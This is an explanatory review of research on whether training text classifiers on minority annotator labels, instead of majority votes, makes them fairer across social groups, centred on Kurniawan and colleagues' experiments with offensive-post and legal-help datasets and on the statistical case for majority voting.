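# Do minority annotator labels make language models fairer?

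## Majority votes, minority labels and group fairness

Many language models learn to classify text from examples that people have labelled. For example, a company that wants to detect offensive posts might pay people, called annotators, to label a few thousand posts as offensive or not, then train a model to reproduce their labels. Annotators make mistakes and differ in judgement, so careful developers collect several labels for each post. When the labels conflict, developers usually take a majority vote, keeping the label that most annotators chose and discarding the rest.

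The discarded labels might affect fairness, meaning here how equally the trained model treats social groups. *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (Kurniawan, Mistica et al., 2025) proposes two opposing hypotheses. Training on all the labels preserves minority views, which should make the model fairer. But it also tends to improve overall performance, and earlier work found that performance and fairness often trade off, so it might make the model less fair. This is the only study so far that tests the link directly. Most of the other evidence comes from related work on why annotators disagree and how to train a model when they do.

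### Four ways to use five votes

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, paid crowd-workers in the United States to judge whether 10,753 tweets were offensive, with five people reading each tweet. All five agreed on about 42% of the tweets, while 29% split four to one and 28% split three to two, so a majority vote overrules at least one person on more than half of them. An ordinary sample would probably show less disagreement, because the researchers deliberately over-sampled tweets on which a set of automatic classifiers had disagreed.

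One of the four-to-one tweets, which they reworded slightly so that nobody could trace it, reads "Come on man! Lock'em up!!! #maga". Four annotators judged it not offensive and one judged it offensive. A developer can turn those five votes into training data in several ways:

| Method | Training data from this tweet | What the data keep |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One example, labelled "not offensive" | The winning label |
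| Soft labels | One example, with the target 0.8 "not offensive" and 0.2 "offensive" | The size of the split |
| Repeated labelling | Five examples with the same text, four labelled "not offensive" and one "offensive" | The size of the split |
| Per-annotator model | One text with five separate targets, one for each annotator | The size of the split and who dissented |

The choice changes what the model learns to predict. Let $q$ be the probability of "offensive" that the model assigns to the tweet. Training lowers a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. Under majority vote the loss is $-\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q=0$, so training pushes the model towards complete confidence that the tweet is harmless. With soft labels the loss is $-0.2\log q-0.8\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q=0.2$. Developers can also raise or lower the minority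 label's weight in the soft labels with a number called a temperature.

Repeated labelling gives $-\log q-4\log(1-q)$, five times the soft-label loss, so it too has its minimum at 0.2. Unlike soft labelling, it gives a tweet with five votes more weight than a tweet with three, and the model trains on the votes one at a time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, studied a similar method that draws one vote at random for each example on every pass through the data. They proved that its expected loss equals the soft-label loss. The random draws only add variance to the training steps, equal to $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of votes for label $k$. This is 0.32 for a four-to-one split and zero for a unanimous item. In their tests on images, random drawing and soft labels performed equally well when the model had the full distribution of votes. With only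 five votes per image, random drawing predicted the full distribution slightly better. The way the votes are presented therefore has some effect, but both methods give the model the same information about minority labels.

A per-annotator model keeps more information than a majority vote because it predicts each annotator's label separately. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) built a version in which one shared network turns the text into a list of numbers, and a separate output layer, or head, for each annotator predicts that person's label from the list. Training adds up the errors only for the annotators who labelled the text, so it works even though most of them saw only part of the collection. They built it partly because majority labels can contradict each other even when every annotator is consistent. If one panel finds a phrase offensive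 and a different panel, reading it in another sentence, does not, majority vote gives the same phrase two labels.

But a moderation system normally needs a single answer, and these researchers got one by taking the majority of the heads' predictions, so minority views learned in training can still be outvoted. For *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained the same small language model on majority votes, on soft labels and with 106 annotator heads, using posts that three people had each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. On posts where the annotators had disagreed, the predictions matched a minority label 29% of the time after majority-vote training and 31% of the time with either alternative. The researchers note that averaging the heads, as they did, can remove minority predictions that individual heads have learned.

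The newest comparison suggests that soft labels change where models err. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had three native speakers label each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments for sexism. With soft labels, the models' scores against the majority vote stayed about the same, but their predictions moved closer to the annotators' labels on contested comments and further from them on unanimous ones.

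### Labels, dissenters and social groups

The word "minority" is confusing in this literature because it has several meanings. A minority label is one that fewer annotators chose for an item than chose the most common label. Some researchers use "minority annotators" to mean people who often disagree with the majority. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) applies the term to the quarter of annotators whose labels least resemble the majority vote. A minority group is a social group that is small in the population or in the annotator pool.

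The labels that a majority vote discards may not come mainly from annotators in minority groups. Suppose five people label ten tweets, and that four of them are Christian and one is Muslim. One of the Christians is in a hurry and dissents alone on six tweets. The Muslim annotator dissents alone once, on a tweet about a mosque. Majority vote discards seven labels, six of them from the hurried annotator, who belongs to the largest group. A developer who gives extra weight to every minority label will amplify those six hasty labels as well as the label on the mosque tweet, which the majority may have been badly placed to judge.

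In real annotator pools, dissent and group membership can overlap only slightly. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how far each of 1,481 annotators agreed with the majority about whether texts were positive or negative, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37. This difference was statistically significant, while differences by gender and political affiliation were not. Within each racial group, the standard deviation was about 0.26, five times the gap between the averages. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator agrees with the majority more than a randomly chosen White annotator about 45% of the time. Race therefore predicted dissent only weakly in this pool, and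 a developer could infer little about an annotator's race from most minority labels there.

### Whose group counts

Claims about fairness also depend on whose group membership the researcher looks at. If a Black teenager writes a post about an elderly neighbour and five annotators in their thirties label it, a study could classify the post by the teenager's groups, the neighbour's or the annotators'.

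Toxicity labels and classifiers can harm different groups in different ways. If the annotators come from a narrow range of social groups, their labels may under-represent other people's judgement, which is the problem Prabhakaran's team measured. If a model misses insults aimed at old people, it harms the people the posts are about. A model harms writers when it mistakes their way of speaking for abuse, and Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite several studies in which toxicity classifiers overestimated the toxicity of African American Vernacular English.

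Kurniawan and colleagues used two datasets and defined groups differently in each. The first contains social media posts, which they grouped by the kind of people each post targets. The second contains requests for legal help, which lawyers had sorted by area of law. The researchers grouped these requests by what the writers reported about themselves, such as being a senior or being at risk of homelessness. Neither fairness score uses the annotators' own groups, so if minority labels make a model fairer in this setting, they must do it indirectly, by providing better information about texts that concern a group or that its members wrote.

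### Measuring fairness between groups

Group fairness means that a model performs similarly for people or texts inside and outside a given group. The best-known version comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It uses recall, also called the true positive rate, which is the share of real positive cases that the model finds. For a group $g$,

$$\text{recall}_g=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,\ A=g),$$

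where $Y$ is the true answer, $\hat{Y}$ is the model's prediction and $A$ is the group. A model satisfies equal opportunity when recall is the same in every group. The equal opportunity gap measures how far it falls short. With two groups the gap is the absolute difference in recall, as in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025). With more than two, a common choice is the largest difference between any pair, which *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) adopts.

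Suppose a test set has 100 offensive posts about women, 100 about Muslims and 100 about disabled people, and the model flags 80, 75 and 60 of them. The recalls are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60, so the gap between the highest and lowest is 0.20. A developer could close the gap by improving the model on posts about disabled people. It would also close if the model got worse and flagged only 60 posts in every group, or if it flagged every post, offensive or not. The gap therefore means little without the recalls and the false alarm rate. Hardt and colleagues define a stricter condition, equalized odds, which also requires equal false alarm rates, but a model that flags every post still satisfies it.

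Kurniawan's team uses a ratio instead of a difference, dividing a model's performance on the group it serves worse by its performance on the group it serves better. A model that scores 0.60 on posts about disabled people and 0.80 on all other posts would get 0.75, where 1 means parity.

All of these measures need a true answer $Y$. In one of the 2016 paper's examples, $Y$ is whether a borrower defaults on a loan, which the lender eventually finds out. No later event shows whether a tweet is offensive, so researchers use the annotators' votes as $Y$. If they use majority votes, a post that only the minority found offensive does not enter the recall calculation.

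### From error to human label variation

Majority vote makes most sense if each text has one correct label and annotators sometimes miss it. Much early work on disagreement started from that assumption, including statistical models that estimate how error-prone each annotator is. In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) accepted the assumption for questions such as whether "learn" is a verb, but rejected it for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, as distinct from errors such as lapses of attention. Plank chose "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the conflicting views cannot all hold.

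On this account, a developer can resolve variation, by voting or by dropping contested items, or embrace it, by training on the separate labels. Plank reported in 2022 that aggregation into a single label was still the most common solution, and listed distinguishing errors from signal as an open challenge. This challenge matters a great deal for fairness because, although the concept of human label variation allows for legitimate minority labels, a developer can't tell from the definition whether a particular dissenting vote is legitimate.

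Later papers go further. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) argues that where annotators legitimately disagree, a model should learn the distribution of their votes, and that this distribution should not be treated as a noisy estimate of something else. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) argues that developers should preserve variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), whether or not it improves performance.

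In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 120 works and trace disagreement between annotators to the text, which may be ambiguous or lack context; the task, which may have vague instructions; and the annotators, who differ in identity and preferences and also make mistakes. Models have moved in the same direction as the theory, from inferring a single hidden truth to predicting the labels of individual annotators, then of groups, and most recently the whole distribution of labels. Some newer models represent each annotator with a learned list of numbers instead of a separate head, which lets them handle thousands of people who each labelled only a few examples.

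In their survey, Xu and Jurgens are more cautious about fairness. They find that most evaluations report differences between groups without defining what result should count as fair. They also warn that the effect of identity depends on the task, since social background shapes judgements of toxicity more reliably than judgements of word similarity. They add that disagreement in existing datasets may reflect confusion and fatigue as well as real differences of perspective.

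There are four views of what minority labels do for fairness. The most hopeful is that they carry information about badly served groups that the majority's labels lack, so training on them makes a model fairer. Sceptics think that minority labels are mostly errors and that voting rightly removes them. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) gives this view some mathematical support by proving that, under certain conditions, the fairness gap in aggregated labels converges exponentially fast to the gap in the true labels. Others would weight dissent by who the annotator is, so that a Muslim annotator's objection to a tweet about a mosque counts for more than another annotator's careless mistake. The benefit may also come from the softness of the targets, because a model trained on less confident labels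 might treat groups more equally whatever the minority labels contain.

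## The evidence that minority labels make a model fairer

The best evidence that minority labels make models fairer comes from a private collection of requests for legal help. Kurniawan and colleagues (Findings of EACL, March 2026) reported that models trained on every lawyer's labels treated groups of help-seekers more equally than models trained on the majority vote, and performed better overall. In the same experiment on a public collection of social media posts, performance usually improved but fairness barely changed. How far the legal result generalizes depends on how the researchers scored fairness and how the two collections differ.

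### Posts and legal requests

The posts come from the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), described in *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019). The corpus has 44,671 English posts from Twitter, Reddit and hate sites. Three paid workers in the United States or Canada read each post and answered yes, maybe or no to whether it could be offensive to anyone. Pairs of workers gave the same answer about 76% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.51. About 82% of the workers were White and 4% were Black.

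Annotators who thought a post might be offensive also recorded which group it targeted, if any. Kurniawan and colleagues sorted these answers into seven broad categories, such as race, gender and disability. They put a post in a category if any of its three annotators had named a group in that category. On this dataset, a model is fair if it judges the offensiveness of posts that target, say, disabled people as well as it judges that of all other posts.

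The legal requests come from Justice Connect, an Australian charity that finds free lawyers for people with legal problems. People describe their problems on its website in their own words, often without knowing which legal terms apply. *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2024) quotes a request from a hospital patient who wrote "I want the right to go home, NOT aged care!" This request falls under both elder law and guardianship.

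The dataset built from these requests, TAG, has about 11,000 texts. On average, 5.5 practising lawyers read each text and ticked every area of law that seemed relevant, from a list of 33 options that includes "Not a legal issue". Alpha was 0.454 on a random tenth of the data, so by this measure the lawyers disagreed slightly more than the crowd-workers did. The help-seekers reported whether they belonged to any of six groups: Indigenous people, people who were homeless or at risk of homelessness, LGBTQ+ people, people on low incomes, public housing tenants and seniors. A model is fair on TAG if it recognises legal problems equally well for people inside and outside a group.

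### How the researchers trained and scored the models

The team chose its training methods from its own earlier comparison. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) tried 14 methods on six datasets, including TAG. Two of the simplest, repeated labelling and soft labels, did best, each clearly beating majority vote in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric.

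The fairness study uses both of these and adds two methods that start from the same vote shares as soft labels but train on a different loss. One minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between the predicted shares and the annotators' actual shares. The other directly maximises soft F1, the score that the researchers also use to test the models. In the 2025 comparison, the soft F1 method sometimes produced useless predictions when some classes were much more common than others.

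The researchers fine-tuned two language models with each method, and with majority vote as the baseline. RoBERTa, released in 2019, has about 100 million parameters, and OLMo 2, released in late 2024, has 7 billion. Both are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but companies still use models of this size to sort large volumes of text.

An ordinary accuracy score needs one right answer per text, so it can't give a model any credit for predicting that annotators will split. Soft F1 compares shares instead. Take one class, such as elder law. Let $a_i$ be the share of annotators who chose it for text $i$, and let $m_i$ be the probability that the model gives it. Soft F1 divides the overlap between the two by the average of their totals:

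$$\text{soft F1}=\frac{\sum_i \min(a_i,\,m_i)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sum_i a_i+\sum_i m_i\right)}.$$

Suppose three of five lawyers tick elder law on one request and one of five ticks it on another, so the shares are 0.6 and 0.2. A model that predicts exactly those shares scores 1. A model that has perfectly learned the majority votes predicts 1 and 0. Its predictions overlap with the shares by 0.6, and the two totals average 0.9, so the model scores 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67. For overall performance, the researchers use the same formula but sum the overlaps and totals over all classes as well as all texts.

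The team measures fairness as the ratio of the worse soft F1 score to the better one, calculated separately for each group and class. When both scores are zero, they set the ratio to 1, so a model that fails both sides completely counts as fair. They average the ratios over groups, then over classes. Justice Connect supplied the weights for the TAG averages, based on its priorities for help-seekers and areas of law. For SBIC, where nobody had a particular use in mind, every group and class got the same weight.

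### Results with ordinary averages

The table compares each method with majority vote, using the researchers' significance tests. A fairness score of 100 means parity for every group and class.

| Model | Training method | SBIC performance | SBIC fairness | TAG performance | TAG fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Repeated labelling | Better | No clear change | Better | Better |
| OLMo 2 | Soft labels | Better | No clear change | Better | Better (62.3 to 72.2) |
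| OLMo 2 | Jensen-Shannon | Better | No clear change | Better | Better |
| OLMo 2 | Maximising soft F1 | Better | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| RoBERTa | Repeated labelling | Better | No clear change | Better | Better |
| RoBERTa | Soft labels | No clear change | No clear change | Better | Better (67.3 to 72.3) |
| RoBERTa | Jensen-Shannon | No clear change | No clear change | Better | Better |
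| RoBERTa | Maximising soft F1 | Better | Worse | No clear change | No clear change |

On TAG, the three methods that don't maximise soft F1 improved both performance and fairness for both models. Soft labels raised the fairness score by about 10 points for OLMo 2 and 5 for RoBERTa. On SBIC, seven of the eight fairness differences were not significant, and the eighth was a drop in fairness with the method that is prone to collapse.

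These results are evidence against the worry that training on all the labels improves a model's performance but makes it less fair. Performance improved significantly in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and fairness fell significantly in only one of those 12. Kurniawan and colleagues also note that the methods with the best performance tended to have the best fairness. This is consistent with the view that minority labels make models fairer, but it raises the possibility that fairness improved on TAG only because the models got better at everything.

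The ratio can rise without the gap between groups shrinking. Suppose a model scores 0.37 inside a group and 0.60 outside it, a ratio of about 0.62, which is close to OLMo 2's average after majority-vote training. If both scores rise by 0.05, the ratio rises to 0.65 but the difference is still 0.23. To bring the ratio to 0.72 this way, both scores would have to rise by more than 0.2, which would be a very large improvement from changing the labels alone. A general improvement therefore probably explains part of the TAG gain but not most of it.

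Another objection is that soft F1 favours models trained to reproduce vote shares. The researchers reply that majority vote beat many of the alternatives on soft metrics in their earlier comparison, so using all the labels doesn't guarantee a better score. But this does little to answer the objection for repeated labelling and soft labels, the two methods that usually beat majority vote.

Better evidence comes from a test in which Kurniawan and colleagues showed 18 lawyers pairs of predictions for real TAG requests and asked which was more accurate. The researchers used about 1,250 of these judgements to rank 13 training methods. For RoBERTa, soft labels came fifth and majority vote eighth. For the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, soft labels came first and majority vote fourth. So the lawyers generally preferred soft-label predictions to majority-vote ones, and their judgements didn't depend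 on a formula that rewards soft labels. Repeated labelling came sixth for RoBERTa but eighth for LLaMA, below majority vote. The test gives only mixed support to soft F1 itself, because its scores correlated strongly with the lawyers' preferences for RoBERTa (0.80) but weakly for LLaMA (0.34, which was not statistically significant).

The researchers describe all the significant differences in the fairness study as "huge", based on Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two methods by the variation between training runs. They ran each method three times, and three runs on the same data can give very similar results, which makes d very large and very uncertain. For soft labels on TAG with RoBERTa, the 95% interval for the fairness effect runs from 9.5 to 58.6, where anything above 2 counts as huge. A value like this is good evidence that retraining the same model on the same data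 would give a similar gain, but not that the gain is large enough to matter to a help-seeker. The rise of 5 to 10 points is more informative about that.

### Changing the weight of minority labels

Soft labels and majority vote differ in more than whose labels the model is trained on. For example, the researchers tuned RoBERTa separately for each method, and on TAG the best learning rate for soft labels was about six times the best one for majority vote. To test whether the minority labels themselves made the model fairer, they kept the soft-label method and varied how much weight those labels got.

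They did this with a temperature, $\tau$. If $n_k$ annotators chose class $k$, its weight in the training target is

$$q_k=\frac{n_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

Suppose four lawyers think a request is mainly about housing and one thinks it is mainly about elder law. The formula squares the votes at a temperature of 0.5, giving a ratio of 16 to 1, and takes their square roots at a temperature of 2, giving 2 to 1.

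| Temperature | Weight of the majority label | Weight of the minority label |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Very high | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A class that no annotator chose has a weight of zero at every temperature. The researchers changed the temperature only for training and tested every model against the natural shares.

On TAG, fairness was low at low temperatures and rose, along with performance, until the temperature reached 1. Above 1, performance fell while fairness stayed roughly level. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that the fairness gain comes from the minority labels.

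It seems safer to conclude only that discarding minority labels makes a model less fair on TAG. As the temperature rises from near 0 to 1, the weight on these labels rises from almost nothing to their natural share, and the model becomes fairer. Temperatures above 1 give minority labels extra weight, but the researchers found no further gain in fairness there. A developer who set the temperature to 2 in the hope of a fairer model would probably get a worse model that was about equally fair.

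It isn't surprising that performance peaks at 1, because that is the temperature at which the training targets match the test labels. The flat line for fairness is more interesting. For a ratio to stay level while performance falls, the model has to get worse both inside and outside the groups, in about the same proportion. (A fairness ratio can even rise because the better-served side loses more.)

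The test also doesn't separate the effect of minority labels from the effect of softer targets, because lowering the temperature removes the minority labels and makes the targets more confident at the same time. Some of the gain might therefore come just from softer targets. A developer could get those by label smoothing, which moves a little probability to the other classes regardless of how annotators voted.

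### When the worst-served group comes first

The main results use ordinary averages, in which a high fairness score for one group can make up for a low score for another. Not everyone would accept that trade. The researchers therefore also tried a generalised mean,

$$M_p=\left(\sum_g w_g\,s_g^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $s_g$ is the fairness score for group $g$, $w_g$ is its weight and the weights add up to 1. The exponent $p$ sets how much the low scores count. At $p=1$ this is the ordinary weighted average. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score, and as $p$ rises towards infinity it approaches the highest. The same formula, with its own weights and exponent, combines the classes.

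Whether a change counts as an improvement can depend on $p$. For example, with two equally weighted groups, a new training method might raise one group's fairness score from 0.90 to 1.00 but lower the other's from 0.50 to 0.48.

| Fairness scores | $p=-15$ | $p=1$ | $p=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.50 (old method) | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 and 0.48 (new method) | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

The new method is fairer when judged by the ordinary average, but less fair when judged mostly by the worse-scoring group or with $p=-15$.

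Kurniawan and colleagues drew 10,000 random settings each for averaging over groups and over classes, sampling the weights uniformly and $p$ uniformly between −15 and 15. For each setting, they tested whether majority vote was significantly fairer than each of the other methods. For most combinations of model and method, majority vote was significantly fairer in fewer than 30% of the settings. The exception was again RoBERTa with the method that maximises soft F1, where the figure was under 40%. The methods that use all the labels were significantly fairer than majority vote in up to about a quarter of the settings. The pattern was similar on both datasets.

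The researchers read this as evidence that keeping minority labels generally doesn't harm fairness. The result supports that limited claim, but it is much weaker than the one from TAG with ordinary averages. Gains and losses were about equally common, and in many settings the test found no difference.

The random settings are also unrepresentative of what people might want. If the exponents for groups and for classes are independent draws, only about one setting in nine has both between −5 and 5. The others give almost no weight to either the high scores or the low ones at some step of the calculation. The percentages therefore aren't a reliable estimate of how often minority labels would help in typical applications.

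The results are more informative when separated by the value of $p$. In the middle of the range, where all groups count about equally, majority vote was rarely fairer. At high values it almost never was, but those settings reward a model for its best-served groups, and the researchers know of nobody who measures fairness that way. At low values, which give the most weight to the worst-scoring groups or classes, the benefit of minority labels disappeared, and majority vote was significantly fairer in about half of the settings.

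The researchers describe the two approaches as comparable at low values of $p$, which seems a little generous to the minority labels. They don't report how often the minority labels gave a significant gain in the other half. A charity that cared most about its worst-served clients would have no reason, from these results, to expect that keeping every lawyer's label would make its model fairer. This matters because helping the worst-served groups is a large part of why people hope that minority labels improve fairness.

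### Why the lawyers' minority labels might help

The researchers offer one possible, untested explanation for the gain on TAG. Some legal specialisms are rare. If a lawyer with a rare specialism notices something in a request that the other lawyers miss, that lawyer's label will be in the minority. If particular kinds of client also tend to have the problems that specialism covers, a majority vote will discard useful labels from their requests more often than from other people's.

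Suppose an older woman writes that her son has stopped repaying a loan he took out against her house. Four lawyers tick the areas for debt and property. The fifth, who often works with older clients, recognises a common form of financial abuse and ticks elder law as well. Majority vote drops that label. If this happens often, a model trained on majority votes will tend to miss elder law issues in requests from seniors, who most need help with them.

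This explanation is plausible, and it explains why the lawyers' labels could help a group whose members did none of the labelling. It also fits the team's view that lawyers disagree on TAG partly because they have different specialisms and years of experience. But it rests on two assumptions, and either could be wrong. Minority labels might come mostly from lawyers who were tired or who tick more boxes than their colleagues, rather than from specialists. Or they might come from specialists whose areas are spread evenly over the six groups of clients.

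A researcher with access to the data could check both links by recording each lawyer's specialism, then seeing whether lawyers who dissent by ticking an area tend to specialise in it and whether the areas they add are more common among some groups of clients. The researcher could then test the whole explanation by training one model without the specialists' minority labels in their own areas, and another without an equal number of other minority labels chosen at random. If the explanation is right, the first model should lose much more fairness than the second. If both lose about the same amount, the lawyers' expertise probably isn't what matters.

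Minority judgements from these lawyers may not help with every task. The lawyers also highlighted the passages that supported each area they ticked, and in 2024 Kurniawan and colleagues trained models to find those passages. With the language model BERT, training on passages that most lawyers had highlighted gave an F1 score of 18.2% for exact matches, while training on every lawyer's highlights separately gave 11.8%. With a stronger model, DeBERTa, the two scores were nearly equal, at 19.0% and 18.2%.

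This test measured performance rather than fairness, and lawyers may disagree about highlights for more trivial reasons than they disagree about areas of law. Two lawyers with the same reason in mind can start their highlights three words apart. Still, the lawyers were experts in both tasks, so expertise alone doesn't guarantee that a minority judgement is useful for training.

### Why the posts might differ

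If minority labels carry information about badly served groups, it is unclear why they didn't make models fairer on SBIC. The amount of disagreement is unlikely to explain this, since the two datasets have similar alpha values. The datasets differ in many other ways, and two datasets are too few to show which differences matter.

The most obvious difference is expertise. A lawyer who dissents may know something that colleagues don't, whereas a crowd-worker who dissents about a joke has no special training in what offends people. The number of votes also differs. With three annotators, a lone dissenter's vote always makes up a third of the soft label, whether it was thoughtful or careless. With five or six, a single careless vote counts for less, and two annotators can dissent together and still be a minority, which is harder to explain as a mistake.

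SBIC and TAG also collect labels differently, and majority vote may destroy more information on TAG as a result. On SBIC, each worker gives one answer about offensiveness, so a majority vote replaces the dissenter's answer with another answer to the same question. On TAG, the lawyers can tick several areas, and the usual rule keeps an area only if more than half of them tick it. An area that only one or two lawyers recognised is therefore left out of the training data.

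Workers in SBIC named a target group only if they thought a post might be offensive. Every post in a group therefore has at least one vote for "yes" or "maybe", and posts that all three workers found harmless are outside every group, even if they are about disabled people. Part of the measured unfairness on SBIC probably reflects this difference in content, which no choice of training labels could remove.

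Some of these explanations would be easy to test. The researchers could keep only three lawyers' labels for each TAG request and check whether the fairness gain remains. They could also sort SBIC posts by the groups they mention, using a list of words or a separate set of annotators, so that harmless posts about a group count as posts about that group.

### Small groups and a single private dataset

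All the evidence of a fairness gain with ordinary averages comes from TAG, as does the temperature test. TAG is private because it contains confidential legal problems, so other researchers can't retrain the models or try a new training method on it. They can check the scores, because the team has released the annotators' vote shares and the models' predictions for the development and test data.

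The groups in the TAG test data are also very small. Many people declined to say whether they belonged to a group, and the researchers left them out of the comparison for that group.

| Group | Test requests from members | Test requests from non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous people | 35 | 317 |
| Homeless or at risk | 154 | 64 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 29 | 8 |
| People on low incomes | 135 | 148 |
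| Public housing tenants | 19 | 109 |
| Seniors | 164 | 90 |

The researchers compared 29 requests from LGBTQ+ people with 8 from other people, separately for each of the 33 areas of law, which leaves very little data for each comparison. Requests of this kind get about three areas each on average, so the eight requests probably cover at most 24 of the 33 areas. If no lawyer ticked an area on any of the eight, soft F1 for those requests is zero in that area whatever the model predicts. The fairness score for the area is then 0 if a lawyer ticked it on a request from an LGBTQ+ person, and 1 if no lawyer did.

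These fixed scores are the same for every training method, so they can't have created the TAG gain. But they reduce the number of comparisons behind the gain below the 198 that 6 groups and 33 areas would give, and many of those comparisons involve only a handful of people. The three training runs show how much the result depends on chance in training, but not how much it depends on which help-seekers are in the test set, because all three use the same split of the data. Repeating the experiment over several random splits would help measure that. SBIC has much larger groups, from 58 posts about people's bodies to 819 about race, and fairness barely changed there.

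### Evidence from irony

In a more recent experiment, performance also improved but fairness did not. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) used EPIC, a dataset of short texts that men and women had labelled as ironic or not. The men found irony in 32% of cases and the women in 30%, but the majority answer among the men differed from the majority answer among the women on 26% of the texts.

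The researchers measured how well a model predicted the vote shares of each gender, using the Brier score, a squared error where lower is better. A model trained on majority votes scored 0.283 for men's labels and 0.318 for women's, so it represented women's judgements less well. Adjusting the same model's confidence after training reduced the errors to 0.212 and 0.249. Training on soft labels instead reduced them slightly more, to 0.205 and 0.244. This further improvement was statistically significant for both men and women over 50 runs, but the gap between men's and women's errors was 0.038, compared with 0.037 for the adjusted majority-vote model.

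Fairness here concerns which annotators' reading of a text the model reproduces, whereas in the legal study, on TAG, it concerned whose legal problems the model recognises. The stakes are also lower, and there is only one pair of groups. Bisharat and colleagues add that part of the original gap may arise because the women's labels were sparser or more varied, which would make them harder for any model to match.

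They attribute the unchanged gap to the shared model giving only one prediction for each text, which can't match both men and women when they read the same sentence differently. Soft labels move that prediction closer to the pooled votes, which helps both groups on average. To close the gap, the model would need information about who cast each vote.

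## The case for treating minority labels as errors

Many datasets don't record which annotator gave each label, so a developer who finds a lone dissenting label has to guess whether the annotator noticed something the others missed or made a mistake. The case for majority vote is that a mistake is usually more likely, and that a model trained on mistaken labels learns to repeat them.

### How voting removes errors

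Suppose every post has one correct label, and each annotator finds it 90% of the time, independently of the others. A single annotator is wrong on 10% of posts, a majority vote of three on 2.8% and a majority vote of five on 0.9%. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters err independently and each is right more often than not, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Less accurate annotators need larger panels: if each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time and a majority vote of fifteen 95%.

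Slips can also produce a lot of apparent disagreement. Five annotators who each slip 10% of the time would split on 41% of posts even if they had no differences of opinion. About 33% of posts would split four to one and 8% three to two. In the tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues collected, 29% split four to one and 28% three to two. Slips alone could produce that many four-to-one splits, but not that many three-to-two splits, unless some tweets were hard enough that all annotators erred more often on them.

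Majority vote does well where experts can supply the answer. In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) compared crowd-workers' majority votes with expert labels on three language tasks. The majority matched the experts on 90% of items when judging whether one sentence follows from another, 93% when judging how events relate in time, and 99% when judging which sense of a word a writer meant. Nobody can check a judgement of offensiveness this way, so these figures don't show that the majority is right about offence.

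The most important assumption behind majority voting is that annotators make their mistakes independently. If most crowd-workers misread the same dialect phrase as abuse, they outvote the one annotator who knows the dialect. Hiring more annotators from the same pool makes the wrong label more certain.

### Estimating who is reliable

Majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to improve on majority vote without knowing the right answers. They were working on medical records, where several observers might record different things about the same patient.

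Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label when the true label is, say, "offensive". As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets it out, the model also assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. If $h_m(k\mid c)$ is the probability that annotator $m$ answers $k$ when the truth is $c$, and $\pi_c$ is how common $c$ is, then

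$$P(Y=c\mid k_1,\dots,k_M)\ \propto\ \pi_c\prod_{m=1}^{M}h_m(k_m\mid c).$$

The algorithm can start from a guess at the true labels, such as the vote shares. It compares each annotator's labels with the guess to estimate the confusion matrices, uses the matrices to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

The result can differ from the majority label. Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time call a post harmless, and one who is right 95% of the time calls it offensive. If the two labels are equally common, the odds are 19 to 2.25 in favour of "offensive", a probability of about 89%. So someone who thinks that minority labels are mostly errors can still keep the ones that come from reliable annotators.

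This method needs several labels per item. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) points out that with only one label per item, no labels conflict, so the algorithm rates every worker as perfect. Even with more labels, it often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* calls implausible.

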